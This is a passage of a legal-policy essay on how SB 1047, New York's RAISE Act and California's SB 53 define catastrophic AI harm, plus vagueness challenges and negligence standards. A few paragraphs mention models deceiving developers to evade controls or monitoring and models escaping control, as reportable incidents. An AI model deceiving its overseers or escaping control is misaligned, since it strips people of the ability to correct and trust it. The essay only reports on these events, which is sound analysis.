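However, the category about crimes became wider. In June it covered only a "serious or violent felony". California law defines these terms with closed lists, mostly of offences such as murder, robbery and arson. The final text covered any crime in the Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The June text also applied only if the model acted "autonomously", while the final text applied if it acted with "limited" human oversight. Calvin's summary of the August amendments did not mention either change.

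### Automated phishing campaigns

Opponents could have made more of this than they did. After the August amendments, the industry coalition used the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* to urge legislators to vote no. The coalition complained that the bill "still" defined critical harms broadly enough to include "automated phishing campaigns". Phishing messages trick people into handing over money or passwords.

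An ordinary phishing campaign does far too little damage to meet the definition. If victims lost $1,000 each on average, a campaign would need half a million of them to cause $500 million of damage. A campaign of that size could qualify if a model ran it with little supervision, because the model would be doing something that counts as theft when a human does it. Phishing could also qualify with smaller losses to its direct victims if the attackers used it to get a power company password and then blacked out a city.

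The coalition's claim was right about an enormous phishing campaign but misleading about phishing in general. The coalition was also wrong to say "still", because large-scale fraud fitted the definition better after the amendments than before. Ordinary fraud is not on California's lists of serious and violent felonies, so under the June text the coalition would have had to rely on the catch-all or the cyberattack category.

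The alert gave phishing as an example under a heading that covered both the vagueness and overbreadth objections. Phishing supports only the overbreadth objection, because if the coalition was sure that the definition covered phishing, the wording was clear enough at least on that point.

### "Materially enabled" and the exclusions

The bill did not define "materially enabled". In ordinary legal usage, the phrase means contributing substantially to a harm that someone else carries out. A model that translates a bus timetable for a terrorist has helped, but too little to have materially enabled an attack.

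It is harder to say how much help is enough. A court could ask whether the attack would have happened without the model, or whether the model's contribution was large, even if the attacker might have succeeded without it. Calvin explained "materially enabled" with an example that fits the first, stricter test. If a malicious person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the developer's model did not help, the developer would not have materially enabled the harm. Calvin took this to be the existing rule in tort law, but the example is an easy case because the model made no difference.

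The definition excluded some harms. One exclusion covered harms caused by a model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to what that software could do. Another covered harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Because this list included storage, a developer with weak security could be responsible for what a thief did with a stolen model.

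The most disputed exclusion was for harms that came from information in the model's output, if that information was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. Other covered models did not count as sources. This addressed one of the Assembly committee's worries about the June text, that information online might itself have come from an advanced AI. Smaller models could still count, however. As they improved, an ordinary person would have been able to get more information without a covered model, and the exclusion would have grown without any change to the law.

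"Accessible by an ordinary person" is ambiguous. Anyone can download a virology paper, but few people can follow one, so the exclusion is much narrower if access means being able to learn from the paper rather than just obtain it. One commenter on the *Guide to SB 1047*, an online explainer, wanted to exclude anything a human expert could provide, at least for cyberattacks, arguing that some people can already write computer viruses. That test would be easier to apply, but it would exclude the main danger that supporters had in mind, that a model would give expert help to people whom no expert would agree to help.

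The exclusion also covered only information. If a model broke into a water company's network by itself, the developer could not claim the exclusion because the techniques were in a textbook.

### Applying the definition to hard cases

Suppose a trained virologist wants to make a pathogen more dangerous. The relevant findings are scattered across forty obscure papers, and a covered model finds and combines them in three weeks, which would have taken the virologist two years. The pathogen then kills thousands of people. Under the June text, the developer would have a strong defence because all forty papers were publicly accessible. Under the final text, it probably would not. Calvin gave almost this example, the "expert synthesis of obscure virology papers", as a harm that the new wording would include. Although a defence lawyer could reply that an ordinary person can download the papers, the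 synthesis did not exist anywhere until the model produced it.

The next question would be whether saving the virologist two years "materially enabled" the attack. If the virologist was patient and determined, the attack would have happened anyway, only later. But if most people in that position lose interest after a few months, it may not have happened without the model. The developer's logs would record what the model did, but not what the virologist would have done without it.

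Suppose that criminals use a model to phone pensioners and impersonate their grandchildren. They take an average of $1,300 from each of 400,000 people, or $520 million in total. If the model runs the calls with little supervision, this seems to fall under the category about crimes, but it is unclear whether the losses can be added together. The cyberattack category mentioned a "series of cyberattacks". The category about crimes had no such phrase, so a developer could argue that each fraud had to be considered separately. The state could answer that the word "conduct" can easily describe a long campaign.

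The state's answer seems more convincing if a single gang commits all 400,000 frauds than if a thousand unrelated gangs commit them using the same popular model, but the text does not clearly distinguish the two situations. Losses from unrelated frauds using one popular model might reach $500 million over several years, which should have worried developers more than the phishing example did. The result also depends, oddly, on how closely the criminals supervise the model. If they closely supervised every call, the model would no longer be acting with limited oversight, and the state would have to argue that fraud was a grave harm to "public safety and security".

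In another case, a developer publishes the weights of a covered model, and a group spends $40,000 fine-tuning a copy on data about nerve agents. The group uses the copy to make a gas that kills 200 people. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to liability in this situation, where a third party adds dangerous data that the developer never used. It compared the developer to an engine designer who is held "automatically liable" for any vehicle someone later builds around the engine.

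Under the bill, the developer would have been liable only if it had violated one of its duties, but the definition of critical harm would not have protected it. Even if the drafting slip about fine-tuning costs left the altered copy uncovered, the original was still a covered model, and a court could find that it had materially enabled the attack through the copy. The developer also could not easily use Calvin's argument about building a model from scratch, because hardly any criminal group has $100 million to spend on training.

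A better defence would be that the dangerous knowledge came from the added data, and that a small, freely available model would have been just as useful after the same fine-tuning. Engineers could test this by fine-tuning such a model on the same data and comparing the two models. The evidence about causation might therefore be better than in the virologist's case, even though the developer had less control over what happened.

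### Definitions after 2024

By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also by Senator Wiener, defines "catastrophic risk" instead of "critical harm". New York's legislature kept the term "critical harm" in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the table shows the June version.

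| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Adding up losses | A "series of cyberattacks" can count; no general rule | No general rule | Only losses from a "single incident" |
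| Causal link | "Caused or materially enabled" | The same, with extra conditions where another person inflicts the harm | "Materially contribute" |
| Crimes by a model | "Limited" human oversight | No meaningful human intervention | "No meaningful" human oversight |
| Catch-all | Yes | No | No |

The RAISE Act's extra conditions were the most detailed attempt to deal with misuse by third parties. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the third party's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means. A court would know from these conditions what to consider, but it would still have to use judgment in applying each one.

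Anthropic later used much the same figures as SB 53. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that the company's draft bill set the line at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. People sometimes shorten the casualty threshold to "50 deaths". Even the synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes catastrophic risks as causing more than 50 deaths, although the definition a few pages later includes serious injuries. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statute's casualty threshold.

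SB 53 settles some of the doubts about SB 1047. Lawyers would not need to argue over whether twelve deaths are "mass casualties", and losses from many unrelated frauds would not add up to one catastrophe. The synthesis of obscure papers is also easier to classify, because SB 53 excludes public information only if it is accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. "Foundation model" covers general-purpose models of any size, so improvements in small models no longer widen the exclusion.

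This precision narrowed coverage. SB 1047 would clearly have covered an attack in which a hacker blacked out a city by following a model's instructions. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and it has no catch-all for other harms. But the coalition's complaint about phishing applies at least as well to SB 53, which expressly lists "theft by false pretense" among the crimes a model might commit.

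Legislators also had to decide what counts toward the numbers. A serious incident at a listed company can cut its market value by a billion dollars in an afternoon, so they specified that a fall in share value is not damage to property. They did not define "single incident", so lawyers could still disagree about whether a fraud that one gang runs for two months is one incident or thousands.

More importantly, "materially contribute" raises the same causal question as "materially enabled", since nobody knows what the virologist would have done without the model. SB 53 also requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material", so developers must predict harm to apply the definition. The bill sets no minimum probability. A developer knows that it must consider incidents with more than 50 victims, but must still judge whether a one in ten thousand chance of such an incident is material.

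The first year of SB 53 gives some evidence that this matters in practice. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and three of the four kinds require actual harm: death or bodily injury after somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or bodily injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". So when a model misbehaves and nobody is hurt, the duty to report can depend on a forecast of whether the harm could reach 50 victims or a billion dollars.

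The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including what the office calls the "OpenAI-Hugging Face attack", had met the threshold for reporting, and that much of what the public knew about recent losses of control came from companies' voluntary reports. Bauer-Kahan was promoting a bill to fix this, so the account is not neutral, but it fits the wording of the law. Part of the problem is that legislators had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, and better wording of the casualty threshold would not have changed that.

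Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, introduced on December 7, 2026, would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the previous summer's losses of control. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. Both changes put more weight on what a model does and less on how many people it might hurt. A developer can usually find out whether its model has escaped its controls, but can only guess whether the escape might have killed 51 people. Reporting based on a model's behavior should therefore be more predictable for clear escapes, though companies and regulators would still have to decide when an agent that exceeds its instructions is out of control.

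## When a law is too vague to be valid

Legislators can fix some unclear wording by redrafting it, as New York and California did with "mass casualties". A company subject to an unclear law can also ask a court to strike it down. American courts will not enforce a statute so unclear that people cannot tell what it forbids. In the summer of 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 might be that unclear.

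### The letter of August 2

In its letter to Senator Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz called the bill "troublingly vague" and gave two examples. The bill defined artificial intelligence partly as a system that can infer how to generate "outputs that influence physical or virtual environments", without defining "outputs", "influence" or "environments". The firm thought this definition might cover many ordinary tools. It also complained that developers' only guidance on "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty.

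The first example is weak because the definition of AI imposed no duties by itself. A model also had to exceed the bill's thresholds for computing power, and building a spreadsheet takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. The complaint about "reasonable assurance" is much stronger, because AI developers, unlike auditors, had no settled practice that would give the phrase a meaning.

Andreessen Horowitz conceded that litigation could clarify the terms over time, but expected a chilling effect until then. It added that vague laws "may be unconstitutional", particularly those with criminal penalties, and cited three cases in a footnote. The firm predicted legal challenges but did not say that they would succeed.

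The bill included a criminal penalty at that point. A developer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms its model might reasonably cause or enable, and the risk that following the safety plan would not prevent them. Andreessen Horowitz argued that these were judgment calls, and that an officer who left out a severe but unlikely possibility might face prosecution. It expected lawyers to advise companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative.

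### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process of law. A law is too vague if it doesn't give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it is so "standardless" that officials can enforce it against whomever they like. In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police order people to move on if they stood around near a suspected gang member "with no apparent purpose", because each officer could decide what counted as an apparent purpose.

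Courts apply the doctrine more strictly to some laws than to others. The leading case is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), about an Illinois village that required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop complained that it could not tell which of its goods the ordinance covered. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance and explained that courts review economic regulation less strictly because businesses plan ahead, have good reason to read the law and can often ask officials what it means. Courts also accept more vagueness in laws that carry civil rather than criminal penalties, and in laws that punish only people who act knowingly. They are strictest with laws that might deter people from exercising constitutional rights such as free speech.

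A company can argue that a law is invalid for everyone (a "facial" challenge) or only in its own circumstances (an "as-applied" challenge). A challenger whose conduct the law clearly covers usually cannot win by arguing that the law is unclear about other people's conduct.

All this suggests lenient review for a civil duty of care that binds a few large AI companies. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a respectable argument against leniency in a separate opinion in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). He wrote that courts should not review a law leniently merely because it is civil, since civil penalties are now often harsher than criminal ones. A first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a developer $10 million or more, far above the fines for most crimes. But Gorsuch was writing only for himself, and four other justices applied the strict test because the penalty was deportation, which is hard to compare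 with a fine on a company.

### The three cases in the footnote

None of the cases that Andreessen Horowitz cited concerned a law much like SB 1047.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's orders against broadcasters that had aired a few swear words at awards shows and about seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. The Commission had tightened its policy on such brief moments after the broadcasts, then applied the new policy to them. The Court ruled that the broadcasters had lacked fair notice, but did not decide whether the policy itself was too vague. California could have been similarly unfair if it had announced one view of reasonable care and then penalised a developer under a stricter view for an earlier release. That would have justified cancelling the penalty, but not voiding the whole law.

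*United States v. Davis* (2019) struck down part of a federal law that lengthened prison sentences for people who used a gun in a "crime of violence". That part covered any felony that "by its nature" involved a substantial risk of physical force. Under that wording, judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine an ordinary version of the crime and estimate how risky that would be. The justices split five to four, mostly over whether they could read the statute as referring to the defendant's actual conduct instead.

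In *Butcher v. Knudsen* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states considered Montana's requirement that political committees register with the state. The law exempted "de minimis" (trivial) acts, and the court found it unclear which volunteer work was trivial enough to be exempt. Judges demand the most precision from laws that burden political speech, as this one did.

The firm supported its warning about a chilling effect with two more cases, *Reno v. ACLU* and *Doe v. Harris*, both about speech on the internet. But it never argued in the letter that SB 1047 regulated speech. The cases it cited came from areas where courts apply the vagueness doctrine strictly, and it did not show that any part of the bill except the perjury provision fell within those areas.

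### Matters of degree

*Nash v. United States* (1913) is the usual answer to the argument that a standard is void if people cannot tell exactly where the line falls. The government had prosecuted turpentine executives under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, which the Supreme Court had recently interpreted as banning only undue restraints of trade. The executives argued that nobody could know in advance which restraints a jury would find undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that a person's fate often depends on estimating "some matter of degree" the way a jury later will. He gave the example of a fatal act, which may be murder, manslaughter or an accident depending on how dangerous common experience shows it to be. If a standard like that is precise enough for a murder trial, it is hard to see why it should be too vague for a civil penalty.

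Opponents of AI bills have a precedent in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), though Andreessen Horowitz did not cite it. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. Prosecutors had accused a St. Louis grocer of charging too much for sugar, and the justices found no standard for deciding how much was too much. The word "unreasonable" can therefore make a law too vague, even though it is acceptable in many others.

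It is fair to ask whether frontier AI is more like homicide or more like sugar prices. The opponents have a point, because Holmes relied on common experience and few people have any experience of judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But someone applying "reasonable care" at least knows what to weigh: how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and how much it would cost to prevent. The grocer did not know whether a fair price meant cost plus a normal profit, last year's price or what a poor family could afford. Most judges would probably side with Holmes, especially about a civil law.

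The Supreme Court has taken the same view in recent decisions. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a sentencing provision about crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. But Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. In *Dimaya*, Justice Elena Kagan explained that many valid statutes use such terms, and that the problem was applying them to an imagined "ordinary case" of a crime.

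Under SB 1047, a court would have judged a particular model with particular safeguards. The closest the bill came to using an imagined case was in one category of critical harm, which depended on whether the model's conduct would have been a crime if a human had committed it. Even there, the court would have had to imagine only the human, because the conduct was the model's own. Before any disaster, though, the court would have had to predict what a real model might do. That is difficult because of problems with evidence, which more precise drafting would not solve.

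### Two decisions about data security

The closest tests of a general safety duty in a fast-moving technical field come from data security cases. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times and stole payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission sued Wyndham under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The statute does not mention passwords or firewalls, and Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what security the law required.

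The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected that argument in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Since the law was civil and regulated business, Wyndham was entitled only to notice that its conduct could fall within the statute, not to notice of exactly what security the Commission would consider adequate. The Commission alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, used easily guessed passwords and left out firewalls at critical points. The judges thought that a company weighing costs and benefits should have foreseen that such security could violate the statute, certainly after the second break-in. They also mentioned the Commission's published guidance and its earlier settlements with other companies.

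Three years later, the Commission lost *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory where someone had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, exposing the personal data of about 9,300 patients. The Commission ordered it to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such data. The federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed for the sake of argument that the laboratory's security had been unfair, but threw out the order because it demanded a complete overhaul and gave almost no indication of how to carry it out. The judges imagined the Commission returning to court to accuse LabMD of disobeying. Experts for each side would disagree about whether "reasonably designed" required some further precaution, and the judge would have to make up the order's requirements while deciding whether to punish LabMD for breaking them.

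Both courts can be right, because they were ruling on different kinds of command. A statute applies to everybody, in situations the legislature has not seen, and a company can argue about its meaning before being held liable. An order applies to one company whose failings a court or agency has already examined, and disobeying it can bring heavy penalties straight away. Similarly, a legislature may tell people to drive with reasonable care, but a judge restraining one dangerous driver can be expected to be more specific, for example by forbidding the driver to drive at night without glasses.

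Recognising a bad failure is also easier than describing full compliance. The security failures alleged against Wyndham were bad enough that nobody needed to know exactly how good its security had to be. The LabMD order, by contrast, could work only if someone could say what level of security was good enough. Sceptics about duties of care could fairly reply that if an agency cannot say this after years of litigation, a company will struggle to work it out beforehand.

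For SB 1047, the two decisions suggest that the Attorney General could have sued a developer for a lack of reasonable care, but might not have been able to enforce an injunction that only required it to be more careful. The Atlanta court's decision does not bind California's courts, but they too require injunctions to be definite. An order not to release a named model until outside testers had finished a listed set of tests would have been much more likely to be enforceable. Before going to court, the state would therefore have needed a fairly concrete idea of what the developer should do.

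### xAI's suit against Colorado

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has challenged a duty of reasonable care in Colorado. The state's AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination". Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports that xAI sued on April 9, 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that the complaint made six constitutional claims, focused mainly on free speech and equal protection. The complaint also included a vagueness claim, and *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, lists "reasonable care" among the terms that xAI called inadequately defined.

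A passage of the complaint in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* names "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" but not "reasonable care", so that phrase was probably not the main target. This emphasis makes sense because a developer may know how to be careful without knowing what it is supposed to prevent.

xAI also argued that because only the Attorney General could enforce the act, its vagueness "invites arbitrary enforcement". SB 1047 relied on one enforcer too. A single office can be more consistent than hundreds of police officers deciding who is loitering in Chicago, but when there are only a few companies to sue, an Attorney General can also pick out one he or she dislikes.

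Colorado's legislature repealed the act before any court ruled on any of this. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks after the complaint, and the state showed little urgency in defending the law. xAI (2026) pointed out in the complaint that the Attorney General and the governor had asked legislators to delay it until 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on April 27 a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law requires disclosures, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools "materially influence" important decisions.

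xAI's suit is still pending, although Colorado has replaced the act it challenged. LawFuel reports that the pause on enforcement also covers the new law, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Under the order described in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI has 28 days to ask for its injunction once the state adopts final rules. The state set a hearing on proposed rules for October 26, and enforcement was still suspended early that month, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that replacing the act may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. If xAI does press a vagueness claim, it is more likely to target the phrase "materially influence" than the duty of care, which no longer exists.

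### California's training data law

A court has ruled on a vagueness claim against another AI law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve listed topics. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was unconstitutionally vague. The company complained that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point", that the list of topics was open-ended, and that it could not know whether a summary must be "100 words or 100 pages".

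The last complaint has some force. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that the statute does not specify how detailed a summary must be and that the Attorney General had issued no guidance. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, apparently without difficulty, which makes it harder to argue that nobody can work out how to comply, though the state might not accept what they posted.

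In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal district judge in Riverside, California, refused to block the law. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, quotes the decision at length. Bernal thought "high-level summary" might be unclear by itself, but that the list of topics made it precise enough. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He reasoned that the open-ended list was probably enough, because the appeals court had held that criteria can be clear enough without any list of factors.

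The ruling was provisional. Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on the existing record, and left open that later evidence might change the result. He also treated the challenge as an as-applied one, although xAI's written motion had attacked the law on its face as well. This meant that xAI could not rely on puzzles about licensed or adapted systems without showing that it had such systems. The appeals court heard argument on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

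### SB 1047 with and without the perjury penalty

AB 2013 is a disclosure law, so Bernal's ruling is only indirect evidence about duties of care. But his point about lists also applies to SB 1047, whose final text gave four factors for judging reasonable care and called them "relevant but not conclusive". If an incomplete list of topics can make "high-level summary" clear enough, an incomplete list of factors should clarify "reasonable care" at least as much, because courts have long used that phrase.

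The version that Andreessen Horowitz read was more open to a vagueness challenge, but its criminal penalty covered less than the letter's emphasis suggests. The perjury clause applied only to false statements in the certificate. Having a poor safety plan or failing to provide reasonable assurance carried civil penalties. Even if a court had struck down the perjury clause, the safety duties could have survived.

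Andreessen Horowitz also conceded that perjury under California law requires willfulness, including knowledge of the facts. An officer who honestly underestimated a risk would not have committed perjury, and under *Hoffman Estates* a requirement of knowledge makes up for some vague wording. But California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a deliberate falsehood. An officer who certified without qualification that a model posed no serious risk, when nobody could know that, might have faced prosecution. A sensible officer would instead have written "our tests found no evidence of" serious risk and added many caveats. So the firm's prediction about padded certificates was more convincing than its fear of prosecution.

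The August amendments removed the perjury penalty and replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, leaving civil remedies for breaches of the safety duties. After those changes, a facial challenge would have been very hard to win. Like Wyndham, a developer that ignored its own alarming test results would have gained nothing by arguing that the law was unclear in harder cases.

The best challenger would have been a developer like the one with inconclusive virology tests, which had worked carefully and still did not know whether its model was dangerous. It might have argued that the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" gave it no fair notice of a risk that nobody could measure. Courts usually prefer to interpret a statute narrowly rather than strike it down, so a judge troubled by this argument could have read the ban as covering only risks that a careful developer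 would have recognised at the time. The developer might then have won its case without the court invalidating any part of the bill.

### The argument that models are speech

Courts review vague terms more leniently when a law regulates business conduct. xAI argued in Colorado that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", and if courts accept this, they will examine vague terms in AI laws much more strictly. Few courts have had to decide the question. In a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said in May 2025 that she was not ready, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. xAI raised free speech again in July 2026 against a Minnesota ban on technology that generates fake nude images. The judge refused an injunction mainly because the company had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI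 LLC v. Ellison*, which lists no vagueness claim in the case.

Older cases about software suggest a middle position. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. Most of SB 1047 could be defended in the same way, since a law against a model attacking a power grid is aimed at what the model does, regardless of the views expressed in its output.

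The defence is weaker for a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, because the danger comes from the words themselves. Even so, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help the state. The plaintiffs wanted to teach designated terrorist groups how to use international law peacefully, and they challenged a criminal ban on giving such groups "training" or "expert advice or assistance". The Supreme Court accepted that the ban regulated their speech, but found those terms clear enough and upheld it. It contrasted them with words such as "annoying" and "indecent", which depend on subjective judgments. "Unreasonable risk" falls between these two kinds of term, because it calls for a judgment, but one that evidence can inform.

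Duties to publish raise the speech question more directly. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a regulation of commercial speech and thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on that claim, but was not likely to. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported that California's Attorney General defended this classification on appeal in July, calling the disclosures "classic commercial speech". Sokhansanj warns that if courts accepted xAI's broader theory, it would also call into question the disclosure requirements in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 1047's requirement to publish a redacted safety plan would have faced the same challenge, however clearly the legislature had worded it.

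## How courts would give reasonable care its content

A court that upheld a duty of reasonable care would still have to decide what the duty required of a particular developer. In negligence cases, judges and juries compare the cost of a precaution with the risk it would have reduced. They also consider the practices of similar businesses, statutes, official guidance, the company's own rules and expert testimony. SB 1047's four factors covered some of these considerations, and courts could have added the rest.

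### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care followed an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. Men from a tug adjusted the ropes holding a barge, the *Anna C*, which then broke loose and drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

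In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the Second Circuit considered whether a barge owner was partly to blame for an accident that happened while the barge's attendant was absent. Judge Learned Hand reviewed about a dozen earlier cases on absent attendants and found "no general rule". He proposed that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. If the precaution would only make an accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

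Suppose a model could help someone cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so the loss would be about $130 billion. A safety test that cuts the probability of this disaster by 1 in 10,000 is therefore worth about $13 million. By Hand's measure, a developer that skips the test is negligent if the test would have cost $2 million, but not if it would have cost $40 million.

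In an August 2024 alert to legislators, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked whether it is "ever reasonable" to go ahead with a model if the developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm" by third parties. By the same arithmetic, it sometimes is, because withholding a model is itself a precaution, and its cost is whatever people would have gained from the model. If those gains come to $1 billion and the remaining chance of the $130 billion disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $13 million and the developer can reasonably release the model, provided it has already taken the cheaper precautions that were worth taking. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $1.3 billion and the developer should not release it. The break-even chance is about 1 in 130.

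The coalition could fairly reply that nobody knows which of those probabilities is right. One expert might testify that three more weeks of testing would have cut the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000, making the testing worth $130 million. Another might say 1 in a million, making it worth $130,000. Harbor workers in 1944 had seen many barges break loose, but nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

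A court can make some progress without estimating the probability. If a test costs $5 million, it is worth doing as long as it cuts the chance of the $130 billion disaster by more than 1 in 26,000. Jurors may be able to judge whether the test would have cut the chance by at least that much, especially if the model had already shown worrying abilities. Cheap precautions against enormous harms will often clearly be worth taking. The hard cases will be about expensive precautions, such as delaying a release by six months, and developers are most likely to go to court over those.

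Hand himself came to doubt the formula. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), a case about a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote that the statistics needed to estimate the probability are never available and that such calculations are "illusory", useful at most for showing which factor matters. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that Hand never really applied the formula in any of the eleven opinions where he mentioned it. In *Carroll Towing* he used no numbers, and the barge owner lost because the attendant had no excuse for being away. Wright also found that state courts had cited the case only 49 times by July 2002, and that standard jury instructions almost never include the test.

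Wright believes that courts care more about fairness, especially whether someone has exposed others to a serious risk for private gain. On that view, a developer that calculated the value of a test and skipped it to save money might do badly before a jury even if its calculation was correct. Wright notes that companies often have to pay punitive damages for such conduct, and SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek them.

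Wright is a committed critic of the economic approach, which California's courts have not abandoned. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* quotes a decision saying that California law "weighs the benefits and burdens of accident precautions" when judging whether someone had an excuse for breaking a safety statute. A court judging a developer would probably use the formula as Hand came to recommend, to identify what the two sides really disagree about.

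### Industry custom

A developer will often defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do. Hand had dealt with that defence fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, in a case about two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. A gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Several other tows had received a weather report and taken shelter, but the radios on these two tugs were not working. The radios belonged to crew members because the owner had not supplied any, and only one towing company on the coast supplied them.

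Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces much of the 1932 opinion in that case. Judge Hand accepted that what is reasonable is usually what is common, but wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts therefore make the final decision about what care is required. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful, so the tugs' owner was liable for not having one.

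California's courts are also wary of industry custom. The state's supreme court considered it in a 2018 case about the design of a Toyota vehicle. According to the law firm Severson's summary, a manufacturer facing a defective-design claim generally cannot use custom to show that it acted reasonably, because all manufacturers may be lagging behind. It may still be able to use such evidence on narrower points, such as whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. In ordinary negligence cases, jurors may consider custom but do not have to follow it.

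SB 1047's third factor was whether a developer's safety plan was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. This could reward a company for matching a weak norm. If four of five leading developers test their models for only two weeks because they are racing one another, two weeks of testing would count as comparable. Common practice in an old trade is some evidence of what is safe, because people there have learned from thousands of accidents. Frontier developers have no such history, so their common practice is much weaker evidence.

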